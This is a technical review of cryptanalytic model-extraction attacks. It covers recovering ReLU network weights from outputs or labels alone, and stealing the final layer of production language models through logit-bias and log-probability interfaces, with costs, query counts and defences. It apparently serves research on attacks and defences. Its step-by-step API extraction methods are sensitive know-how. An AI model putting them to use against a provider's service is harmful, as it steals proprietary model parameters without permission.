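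The attacks also need equally unusual access. Liu and colleagues still assume a known architecture, unrestricted inputs, and complete outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic. They timed their attacks with the model running on the same desktop processor as the attack. The smaller of the two networks they copied has fewer than 7,000 parameters and took 300 million queries, which would take about five weeks over a network connection at 100 queries a second.

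## Recovering weights when only the predicted label is returned

Until 2024, researchers working on exact extraction believed that an owner could prevent it by returning only the predicted label. Chen and colleagues noted in 2024 that Jagielski, Rolnick, Carlini, Canales-Martínez and their co-authors had all described this as a defence. The earlier attacks depend on jumps in the slope of the network's output, which can rarely be detected from labels alone.

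Suppose that the two-neuron network from the previous section,

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) − 3·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2)

answers "yes" when f is above 6 and "no" otherwise. Neuron P switches at (−1, 0), where f is 0. Every input nearby gets a "no", so the attacker cannot tell that anything has changed.

### The shape of the decision boundary

The labels show where the answer changes from "no" to "yes". In the example, this decision boundary consists of two straight pieces, which follow the lines x₁ − 2x₂ = 2 and x₁ + 7x₂ = 2 and meet at (2, 0). This point is a critical point of neuron Q.

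In any ReLU network, every logit is a linear function of the input within a linear region, so the boundary between two classes, where their logits are equal, is flat there. The boundary can bend only where a neuron switches between active and inactive. An attacker can therefore find a critical point from labels alone by locating a bend in the boundary.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes how to find points where a neuron switches between active and inactive. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them, keeping a pair whose labels differ. Forty queries locate the decision boundary to within a trillionth of the original distance. A second search nearby gives another boundary point, and the attacker moves along the straight line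 through both. The line stays on the boundary as long as it stays in one linear region. Where the boundary turns away from the line, a neuron has switched.

The attacker also needs the direction of the boundary on each side of the bend, which is given by the normal, a vector perpendicular to the flat piece. The attacker changes one feature by a small amount α, which moves the input off the boundary, and then searches for the change β in a second feature that brings it back. The normal's entry for the first feature divided by its entry for the second is −β/α. On the piece x₁ − 2x₂ = 2, for example, raising x₁ by 0.1 requires raising x₂ by 0.05, so the ratio is −0.5 and the normal is a multiple of (1, −2). Repeating this for every feature gives the whole normal, up to a scale factor.

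### From bends to weights

The normals on the two sides of a bend in the decision boundary have the same directions as the gradients that an attacker who sees numerical outputs would subtract. An attacker who sees only labels cannot learn the lengths of those gradients, and so knows only that the neuron's weights are some combination of the two normals.

A second bend of the same neuron removes the uncertainty. Suppose a first-layer neuron has weights (2, 1, 1). At one bend the normals are (1, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1), and every linear combination of them has equal second and third entries. At another bend the normals are (0, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1), and in every linear combination the first entry is twice the third. Only multiples of (2, 1, 1) meet both conditions. The position of either bend then gives the bias, as before, which completes the signature.

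The attacker can also use the normals to tell which bends come from the same neuron. In a network with many inputs, the four normals from two bends usually span four dimensions if the bends come from different neurons. If they come from the same neuron, the normals span only three, because the neuron's weight vector is a linear combination of the two normals at each bend. Once the attacker knows a layer completely, the same reasoning applies to the next one, as it does with numerical outputs.

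Label queries cannot reveal a neuron that never bends the decision boundary. P is such a neuron, because the boundary lies at f = 6 and f is zero or negative wherever P switches on or off.

### The first extraction from labels

Chen and colleagues were the first to extract a functionally equivalent network from labels. The direction of each flat piece of the decision boundary depends on which neurons are active there. Chen and colleagues found that in a network with n neurons, n + 1 particular combinations of active neurons together determine all the parameters.

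The computation needed grows extremely fast with the number of neurons. Chen and colleagues estimate that their attack takes about n·2^(n² + n + k) steps for a network with n neurons and k hidden layers. That is about 17 million steps for four neurons in two layers, and about 5 × 10³⁴ for ten neurons. They also estimate that the number of queries doubles with every added neuron, although Carlini and colleagues describe it as polynomial.

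Chen and colleagues attacked networks with up to 100,000 parameters in a few hours on a single processor core. But according to Carlini and colleagues, none of these networks had more than four hidden neurons, so nearly all the parameters were weights between the inputs and the first layer. The attack works only on models with a single output.

### Nearly a million parameters

Carlini and colleagues removed both limits with an attack they presented at EUROCRYPT 2025. Their method accepts any number of classes, and they argue that the number of queries and the amount of computation it needs grow only polynomially with the number of neurons.

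The main obstacle was that Chen and colleagues had to guess each neuron's sign. Carlini and colleagues start at one of the neuron's bends and walk along the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer makes the boundary bend again. As with the neuron wiggle, later neurons tend to change faster on the active side, so one of them tends to switch sooner there. The side with the shorter walk is therefore probably the active one.

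Single walks are unreliable. In the third layer of Carlini and colleagues' test network, later neurons changed faster on the active side at 82% of the bends for an average neuron, but at only 59% for the hardest neuron. The researchers therefore took a majority vote for each neuron, using at least 100 bends in the first and last hidden layers and at least 1,000 in the two layers between them.

The test network classified CIFAR-10 images with 52% accuracy, which is normal for a fully connected network. It had 832 neurons in four hidden layers (3072-256-256-256-64-10) and 935,370 parameters. Recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors, and most weights were accurate to at least 18 bits. Finding the signs took another 8.5 hours, and all 832 were correct.

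Apart from the raw, single output, the attack keeps the assumptions of the 2020 attack, including a known architecture and unrestricted inputs. The experiment also took four shortcuts:

- Carlini and colleagues computed the boundary's normals from the model's own weights, not by binary search.
- They left out the time needed to group the bends by neuron, which they expected to take weeks.
- They gave the attack exact copies of all earlier layers whenever it moved on to a new one.
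- They supplied the bends and normals for the sign test in advance, using random inputs with coordinates between −5 and 5, although the pixel values in training ran from 0 to 1.

An outsider cannot take the first shortcut because it requires access to the weights. The experiment therefore shows that the boundary contains enough information to determine the hidden layers, but nobody had yet extracted this network from labels alone.

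The output layer also needs a separate method because it has no ReLUs and so produces no bends. Canales-Martínez and Santos (2025) note in *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* that the method of Carlini and colleagues does not recover this layer, and present a polynomial-time method that does. The layer has only 650 parameters in the CIFAR-10 network, but every label depends on them.

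### Neurons that almost never switch

The polynomial-time claim assumes that a reasonable number of queries will find bends for every neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that this assumption fails in deep networks. They call a neuron persistent if it is inactive with probability at most a tiny ε, and dead if it is active with probability at most ε. If ε is below 1/N, an attacker who makes N queries will probably never see such a neuron switch.

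To see how common these neurons are, Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They fed the networks random inputs and recorded how often each neuron was active. For the most extreme neurons in each layer, the probability of the rarer state, active or inactive, fell exponentially with depth.

They also searched for a million bends and counted how many belonged to each neuron. If p is the probability that a neuron is active, its count was proportional to 2p(1 − p), the chance that two random inputs put the neuron in different states. For a neuron active on all but one in a million inputs, that chance is about two in a million.

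Missing a dead neuron does little harm, since its output is almost always zero. A persistent neuron affects the next layer on nearly every input, but an attacker who has not found it treats its output as zero. Ito and colleagues measured the resulting error by leaving one persistent neuron out of the ninth layer and recovering neurons in the tenth. Using more bends reduced the error in the recovered weights at first, but the error then levelled off. It was smaller in wider networks, but the attacker cannot choose the width.

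The exponential trend was measured on two kinds of trained network, so it does not prove that the trend holds for every deep network. Canales-Martínez and colleagues looked for persistent neurons in their network with eight hidden layers and found none. The objection is therefore strongest for networks much deeper than the one Carlini and colleagues attacked.

### Recovering persistent neurons through the next layer

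A ReLU has no effect on a neuron that is always active. In the two-neuron example, P is active everywhere on the decision boundary. Replacing max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) with x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 changes f at many inputs but changes no label, because both versions of f are zero or negative wherever P is inactive.

Ito and colleagues use this fact in what they call cross-layer extraction. Suppose that a persistent neuron computes w·z + b from the previous layer's outputs z, and that a neuron in the next layer gives it the weight v. Its contribution there is

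v·(w·z + b) = (v·w)·z + v·b

which is linear in z. The attacker can therefore treat the next-layer neuron as if it received z directly, alongside the outputs of the ordinary neurons, and solve for all of its weights from its own bends. The weights on z are v·w, which is the persistent neuron's signature. Neither its sign nor its separate bias is needed, because the next layer absorbs them.

If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker obtains only sums of their weights. Different neurons in the next layer give different sums, and enough of these sums can replace the original weights, provided that the copy applies no ReLU to the persistent neurons. Ito and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network with 13 persistent neurons in its fourth layer. The 15 sums they collected spanned a 13-dimensional space, which matched the space spanned by the true weights almost perfectly.

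The copy gives the right answer as long as every persistent neuron stays active and every dead one stays inactive. With n persistent and m dead neurons, this happens with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε. For 13 persistent neurons, 7 dead ones and an ε of one in a million, the bound is 99.998%. It applies to inputs drawn from the distribution used to define ε. If that distribution is random noise, real photographs might switch these neurons more often.

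The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can locate bends without noise. Ito and colleagues call both their attack and that of Carlini and colleagues entirely theoretical because both rely on this assumption. They left open whether either attack would work despite the rounding errors that accumulate in practice.

### Attacks without inside help

Two papers from August and September 2026 replaced many of the earlier shortcuts with steps that an outsider could carry out. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) made grouping bends by neuron much faster. Carlini and colleagues had compared large sets of vectors for every pair of bends. The new attack either checks whether the pair's four normals span only three dimensions or estimates the neuron's direction from each bend and compares the estimates. Grouping 2,000 bends took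 about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the older method.

Chen, Tang and colleagues estimated that the older method, though it runs in polynomial time, would take about 94 years to group 100,000 bends for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 architecture that Carlini and colleagues had used. Their own method recovered the first layer's signatures in about six hours and the signatures of 238 of the second layer's 256 neurons in about four hours, but they still used the model's gradients to find the bends.

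Without that help, they recovered the signatures of the first two layers and of 26 neurons in the third layer of a smaller MNIST network, which had 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. They also made the first label-only attack on a convolutional network with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. In LeNet-5, a small classic image network, they recovered both convolutional layers. All the neurons in a convolutional channel share one set of weights, so the attacker can combine bends from different neurons.

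Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, completed the first full extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. Carlini and colleagues had meanwhile added a complete label-only demonstration to their paper, but on an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They chose orthogonal weights and set the biases so that every neuron was active about half the time, which rules out persistent neurons and makes the signs much easier to find.

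The new attack finds signs from the bends already collected for the signatures, without any further walks along the boundary. The boundary's normal on a neuron's active side equals its normal on the inactive side plus a multiple of the neuron's weights. That multiple varies from bend to bend, so the angle between the normal and the signature varies more on the active side. The attacker finds the sign by comparing this variation on the two sides. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this method gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons in layers two to five, using 50 bends per neuron. Walking along the boundary from the same bends gave the right sign for 337. This comparison used exact signatures and exact earlier layers.

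The full attack also has to reject false neurons. Some come from later layers, as they do with numerical outputs. Others arise only with labels, when several bends lie on a single piece of the boundary that is flat relative to a deeper layer. The direction of that piece then looks like a neuron's signature. Ito and colleagues compare each candidate with the measured normals and check whether the boundary bends at the other places where it should if the candidate is real.

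They attacked four networks, each with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. They recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs. They had recovered every neuron in the network with the lowest agreement, so numerical error probably caused the mismatches there. They did not report agreement on real images.

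| Work | Network | Recovered | Inside help | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 3072-256⁽³⁾-64-10 | All hidden layers, one at a time | Normals, earlier layers, bends for the signs | – |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | 3072-256⁽³⁾-64-10 | Signatures of layer 1 and most of layer 2 | Gradients for finding bends | 7 million per layer |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | 64-64⁽⁴⁾-10 | Signatures of layers 1 and 2 and part of layer 3 | None for the signatures | 21 million to 4.9 billion per layer |
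| Chen, Tang and colleagues | LeNet-5 | Convolutional layers | None | 2.1 billion |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 784-16⁽⁴⁾-10 | All but rarely active neurons | None | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 784-16⁽⁶⁾-10 | All but rarely active neurons | None | 106 billion |

The full attack worked on small networks using bends measured during the attack, which resolves the concern about noise for networks of that size. The concern about persistent neurons remains largely unresolved, because Ito and colleagues found none in their four networks and so could not test recovering them. They did use cross-layer extraction to solve a related problem, filling in single weights that never show up at a neuron's own bends. Nobody has yet extracted a deep network with persistent neurons from labels alone.

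The number of queries is a further obstacle. The attack uses almost all of them to collect bends, and each bend takes about 265,000 queries in a network with 784 inputs. With numerical outputs, measuring the gradients at a critical point takes 1,570 queries. At 100 queries a second, the label-only attack on six hidden layers would take about 33 years.

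## Recovering the output layer of a commercial language model

The attacks described so far copy a ReLU network one layer at a time, starting from the input. They do not work on large language models because the inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker cannot change a token by a tiny step to measure a slope. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) started from the output side and recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models through the company's paid interface, for $4 and $12.

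### Why logits reveal the width

A language model condenses the prompt into a hidden state, a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one logit for each possible next token.

logits = W · g(prompt)

The function g stands for everything the model does before the last layer. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden width h. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Their 32,000 logits cannot vary independently, because at most 8,192 numbers determine them.

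In a toy model with three tokens, a hidden width of 1 and W = (2, 1, −3), a prompt with hidden state 1 gives the logits (2, 1, −3), one with hidden state 3 gives (6, 3, −9), and one with hidden state −2 gives (−4, −2, 6). These points all lie on one line through the origin, although three logits could form any point in three-dimensional space. An attacker who sees only the logits can therefore conclude that the hidden width is 1.

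The line's direction gives W up to an unknown scale factor, as with a neuron's signature. For example, W could be (2, 1, −3) or (6, 3, −9).

If the model's hidden width is h, its logit vectors lie in a space of h dimensions. With a width of 2, for example, they would lie on a plane. Once the attacker has h linearly independent logit vectors, every further one is a linear combination of those.

### Reading off the matrix

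Suppose for now that the interface returns all the logits. The attacker sends n random prompts, with n somewhat larger than h, and puts the returned logit vectors in the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the unknown hidden states. The rank of Q, the number of linearly independent columns, is at most h and in practice almost always equals h.

Singular value decomposition finds these directions. It factors Q as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and the diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values, measure how far the data extend along each. In exact arithmetic, only h singular values would be nonzero. Rounding makes the others small but not zero, so the attacker sorts all the singular values and looks for the largest ratio between consecutive values. To find only the width, the attacker needs the logits of just slightly more than h tokens,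 since these have the same rank as the full set.

The same decomposition yields the layer. After the attacker drops the negligible directions,

UΣ = W·G

for some unknown h-by-h matrix G. In the toy model, G is the single unknown factor. This is the same kind of ambiguity as in a language model's attention layers, and the method cannot resolve it. W has one row of h numbers per token and G has h rows of h numbers, so the undetermined share of the layer is h divided by the size of the vocabulary. For the largest LLaMA model, that is about a quarter.

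Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models, whose weights they could check. They found the hidden width exactly or to within one for five, including a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because some of its directions are too weak to detect at the model's normal precision. With the best G, the typical error in W was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with about 0.02 for random weights.

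### Rebuilding logits from log-probabilities

No commercial interface that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities (logarithms of the softmax probabilities) of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100, to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Developers use this setting to ban or encourage particular words, but an attacker can use it to push any token into the top five.

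Let z be the original logits and R the most likely token. The attacker adds a bias B to another token i, large enough to bring it into the top five. The softmax subtracts the same quantity L, the logarithm of its denominator, from every biased logit. The interface therefore returns

y_R = z_R − L

y_i = z_i + B − L

The attacker does not know L, which changes with the bias, but it cancels in the difference y_R − y_i = z_R − z_i − B. Rearranging gives

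z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

Carlini and colleagues print this equation with −B, which does not follow from their own definition of y. A numerical example confirms the plus sign. Suppose R has a logit of 6, i has a logit of −2, and all other tokens have negligible probability. Adding B = 10 to i's logit gives log-probabilities of about −2.13 for R and −0.13 for i. Subtracting i's log-probability from R's gives −2, and adding 10 gives the correct gap of 8. Subtracting 10 would give −12, which is impossible because R has the largest original logit.

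Each query can compare four tokens with R, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. This gives every logit up to a common constant, which the attacker can remove by subtracting the average. The attacker can also use fewer queries by giving four tokens a large bias and a fifth an even larger one, which forces the model to write the fifth token repeatedly. Each repetition lengthens the prompt, so a single query returns four logits for each of several prompts.

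Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness independently. The interface they queried did not always give the same answer to the same query, perhaps because OpenAI ran several copies of the model on different hardware. To identify which copy had answered, they left two of the top five tokens unbiased and measured the gap between their log-probabilities, which was slightly different for each copy.

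The attack still works if the interface hides log-probabilities, but it needs more queries. If the interface always returns the most likely token, the attacker can raise the bias on token i until i replaces R. The bias needed is z_R − z_i, which the attacker can find by binary search. Changing the biases of many tokens at once is more efficient, because each response then shows that one token scored higher than all the others.

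An attacker can recover other tokens' probabilities even from an interface that returns only the top log-probability and allows only a logit bias of 0 or −1. Lowering another token's logit by 1 shrinks the softmax denominator, which slightly raises the top token's probability. The size of the rise gives the lowered token's probability. The table shows what Carlini and colleagues measured for each type of access.

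| What the interface returns | Bias allowed | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | Large | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability | 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Top token, one bias changed at a time | Large | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Top token, many biases changed at once | Large | 3.7 | 18.0 |

At 3.7 queries per logit, finding a hidden width of 4,096 would take about 62 million queries, or about a week at 100 queries a second.

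### Results on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that the company offered in January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
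| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the matrix only for ada and babbage, with typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 after choosing the best G. For the other three models, they recovered only the width, to protect the weights. OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, and the researchers deleted the data they had collected.

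The singular values also gave evidence of whether a model uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average from the hidden state and so removes one dimension. The model then adds a constant that normally hides this loss, but an attacker can cancel the constant by subtracting the average logit vector. The number of large singular values then falls by one. Carlini and colleagues saw this drop in ada and babbage, as expected for models that use LayerNorm.

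Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width of a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo from nearly 6,000 complete outputs collected in February 2024. The singular values of these outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since designers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs would add false dimensions. The point about faulty outputs is sound, but the one about powers of two is weak, because babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is not a power of two. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 better than it supports 4,096.

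They then suggested, as a further guess, that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, like most known models with a width of 4,096. A model may also contain many parameters that it does not use for every token, and its width gives no information about those.

### How much of the model one layer is

The output matrix makes up about 2% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 0.4%, or about 262 million, in the 65-billion-parameter version. The recovered layer cannot generate text by itself, because it takes as input the hidden state that the other layers compute. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer, since the layers before it are not linear. Later work on inner layers uses other methods and different access to the model.

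Carlini and colleagues wrote that there "appear to be no immediate practical consequences" of learning this layer. They wanted to show that precise extraction could work on a deployed language model at all, and they left open whether it was more dangerous than distillation, which needs only ordinary access. Finlayson and colleagues also considered the harm small, arguing that knowing the width does not help a competitor improve its own model.

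Finlayson and colleagues' method reduces the number of queries needed to collect a complete output. Once the attacker knows the space in which the logits lie, the logits of h tokens determine the rest. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width h of 4,096, the number of queries falls from about 20,000 to 800. Complete outputs are useful for distillation and for reconstructing hidden prompts, but they note that both threats already existed.

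An attacker might also remove some of the ambiguity in W. Companies often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, and Carlini and colleagues point out that probably only one choice of G would turn the recovered matrix into numbers of that form. Finding that G is a hard problem in general, and they did not attempt it.

### The output layer as a fingerprint

Two models with different output layers almost never produce logits in the same space. Finlayson and colleagues proposed using this to check which model a provider is running. They could tell which saved version of a model from Pythia, a family of open models, had produced an output, even among versions from neighboring stages of the same training run. If a model's logits change but their space stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only earlier layers. If the space changes, the provider has changed the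 output layer too.

Anyone who has extracted the space can forge this fingerprint by making up logits that lie in that space. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore uses a stricter constraint, which Carlini and colleagues had already noticed. Most language models scale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last steps, which puts it on a sphere. The output layer stretches and rotates that sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. In tests on several open models, each output was closer to the ellipse of the model that produced it than to any other model's ellipse, by several orders of magnitude.

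Recovering the ellipse would also reduce the ambiguity in W from an arbitrary matrix G to a rotation or reflection. However, determining an ellipse in h dimensions takes about h²/2 outputs, while determining the space takes only about h. For babbage-002, that is about 1.2 million outputs instead of about 1,500. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) estimated that recovering the ellipse would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's September 2025 prices.

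The computation grows with the sixth power of h, and they estimated that it would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters. They recovered an ellipse accurately from a model with a width of 64. The obstacle is therefore computing time, which a faster algorithm could greatly reduce.

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order of the tokens, without their probabilities, is enough to identify a model, because a model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible orders. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, a small Pythia model could no longer produce any of the 100 complete rankings collected from it before the step. The paper also proves that constructing a matrix that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard in the worst case, but the difficulty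 of typical cases is unknown.

### Remedies and what they cost

Removing the logit bias is the simplest defence. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete outputs without the bias. But developers use it to control what a model writes, so Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens.

An attacker who can ban tokens can still recover their ranking by asking for the most likely token, banning it, and repeating until every token is ranked. Finlayson and colleagues (2026) showed that rankings can reveal the hidden width and an approximate output layer. They replaced each logit with the token's rank and applied the same singular value decomposition. This worked fairly well on Pythia-70M, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but the recovered layer was too rough to forge the ranking fingerprint.

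Exploiting the leak through a ban list would be very expensive because the rankings would have to be collected one token at a time. One test used 65,536 complete rankings, which would take over 3 billion queries to collect this way. A provider can prevent the attack by limiting how far down the ranking a customer can see. For Pythia-70M, the recovered layer was no closer to the original than a sister model's layer was until the interface revealed about the top 16,000 tokens.

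Another option is to forbid requests that use both the bias and log-probabilities. This keeps both features, but Carlini and colleagues estimate that it makes the attack only about ten times as expensive. They also considered limiting the number of biased queries per prompt, so that nobody could collect h logits for the same prompt. The provider would have to track queries across all its customers, since an attacker could open several accounts. A limit based on h would also reveal h. Detecting suspicious queries raises problems that apply to other extraction attacks too.

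Adding noise to the logits makes the recovered matrix less accurate but also makes the model's answers less useful. Carlini and colleagues ran only preliminary tests of this defense, which measured the attacker's error but not the loss of usefulness to customers. Ordinary rounding does not stop the attack. When they stored a LLaMA model's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, the attack found the same width with the same number of queries.

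A provider can also hide the model's width by adding false dimensions. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the output matrix of GPT-2 Small and fed them random numbers, small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged. The model then appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. The attacker still recovers the real directions, but mixed with the false ones.

The most thorough remedy is a model whose logits are not confined to a lower-dimensional space. One design puts a nonlinear step between two final layers, with the middle layer wider than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last matrix alone would need more than 10 billion weights. A model that writes single bytes instead of tokens avoids the problem with fewer weights, because it has only about 256 possible outputs, but the provider would have to train a new model.

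### What OpenAI and Google changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the returned log-probabilities, which blocks the cheap attack but not the one that uses the bias alone. Carlini and colleagues do not describe Google's change in detail.

In November 2026, OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* still listed a logit bias between −100 and 100 and log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens, with support depending on the model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only when reasoning is turned off, which is possible for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, return no log-probabilities because their reasoning cannot be turned off.

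The same rule removes the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model picks among likely tokens. The attack that uses only the bias sets the temperature to zero so that the model always returns the top token. Without that setting, an attacker would get randomly chosen tokens, so the rule probably makes this attack harder too.

Google has moved towards revealing more of its models' output probabilities. Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI service could return log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens. The announcement describes no logit bias, which an attacker would need to choose which 20 tokens to see. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of an earlier Gemini model reported reaching a daily limit on such requests after three calls. In another thread, *Missing logprobs support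 in Next Gen "Interactions" API*, a user found that Google's newer interface had no setting for log-probabilities.

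## Recovering weights from smooth activations and transformer blocks

The output-layer attack works because the last layer of a language model is linear. Most of the other weights are in a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which combines information from several tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. Many of these feed-forward networks use a smooth activation function such as GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU. SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid:

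SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

Like ReLU, SiLU is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative. But SiLU's slope changes gradually, while ReLU's jumps at z = 0. GELU has almost the same shape as SiLU. Carlini and colleagues considered ReLU essential to their attack because a network with smooth activations has no critical points, but later attacks work without ReLU.

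### Other networks with kinks

Some alternatives to ReLU still have a kink. PReLU returns its input z when z is positive and s·z when z is negative, and the network learns the slope s in training. Leaky ReLU is the same function with a fixed s. With either function, the gradient jumps by v·(1 − s)·w instead of v·w where the neuron's input is zero, so an attacker can recover signatures much as before.

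The signs are harder to find because earlier methods relied on inactive neurons passing nothing on, which PReLU neurons don't do. In 2025, Chen and colleagues solved this with two methods that find the sign and the slope s together. One of them compares the linear functions the network computes on either side of a critical point. They extracted PReLU networks trained on MNIST, but assumed that s lies between 0 and 1.

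Without that limit, the sign is not uniquely determined. A PReLU neuron with slope s computes the same function as one with slope 1/s if its incoming weights and bias change sign and its outgoing weight is multiplied by −s. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the limit in *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, using a symmetry they call flip-and-scaling. Their attack needs only labels. Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026) extracted networks with Leaky ReLU and several other activation functions in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, using either raw outputs or labels.

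Leaky ReLU may even make deep layers easier to attack than ReLU does, probably because no neuron completely blocks a change in the input. Biswas and colleagues recovered the directions of 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network when it used Leaky ReLU, and none when it used ReLU. However, they gave the attack the network's gradients and hidden activations, and the advantage did not appear in every layer or architecture.

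Max pooling in convolutional networks hides ReLU critical points, as Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*. The point where a neuron switches on or off is visible only if that neuron has the largest value in its patch. But pooling also creates kinks where two neurons tie for the largest value. The gradient jumps there by a multiple of the difference between the two neurons' weights, which are shifted copies of one small set of weights, the kernel. For example, if the kernel is (2, −1), two neighbouring neurons have weights (2, −1, 0) and (0, 2, −1), and the jump is a multiple of (2, −3, 1). The first entry and the negative of the last give the kernel up to scale.

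These ties also help an attacker who does not know the architecture. The nonzero entries at a tie cover the input windows of both neurons, so they show which neurons the network pools together. Liu and colleagues used this to find the type, size and spacing of the pooling patches in convolutional networks of unknown architecture. *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extended extraction to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

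### Curvature instead of kinks

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) attacked networks with GELU, SiLU, sigmoid and other activation functions that are nearly linear outside a narrow zone. On either side of that zone, a GELU neuron behaves almost like a ReLU neuron, contributing either v·w or nothing to the gradient. The attack compares these nearly linear regions and uses higher derivatives, which do not require a kink. For several functions, signatures were easier to recover than with ReLU. They could also identify an unknown activation function, and they conclude that neither smoothness nor keeping the function secret protects a network effectively.

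Second derivatives are useful because they are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network but rarely zero in a smooth one. An attacker can therefore measure them at almost any input, without searching for critical points. Consider a network with one hidden layer and one output:

g(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Its second derivatives with respect to every pair of input features form a matrix called the Hessian:

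H(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ φ''(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) · wⱼwⱼᵀ

The matrix wⱼwⱼᵀ contains the product of every pair of the neuron's weights, so each of its rows is a multiple of wⱼ. The Hessian at another input, or of another output of the same network, is a sum of the same matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ with different coefficients.

Suppose that two smooth neurons have the weights (1, −2) and (1, 1), and that the attacker measures two Hessians. A has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 5), and B has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 6). B alone is not enough, because neurons with weights along (1, 0) and (0, 1) could also have produced it. The attacker needs directions that explain both matrices, and can find them by looking for values of t at which one neuron cancels out of B − t·A. The rows of what remains are then multiples of each other. This happens only at two values:

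- At t = 1, the rows are (1, 1) and (1, 1), which gives the direction (1, 1).
- At t = 2, the rows are (−1, 2) and (2, −4), which gives the direction (1, −2).

The signs remain unknown because w and −w produce the same matrix. When there are many more neurons than Hessians, the attacker cannot cancel all but one neuron in this way. Instead, the attacker starts from random directions and adjusts them and their coefficients by computer until they reproduce all the Hessians at once.

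### One block of a vision transformer

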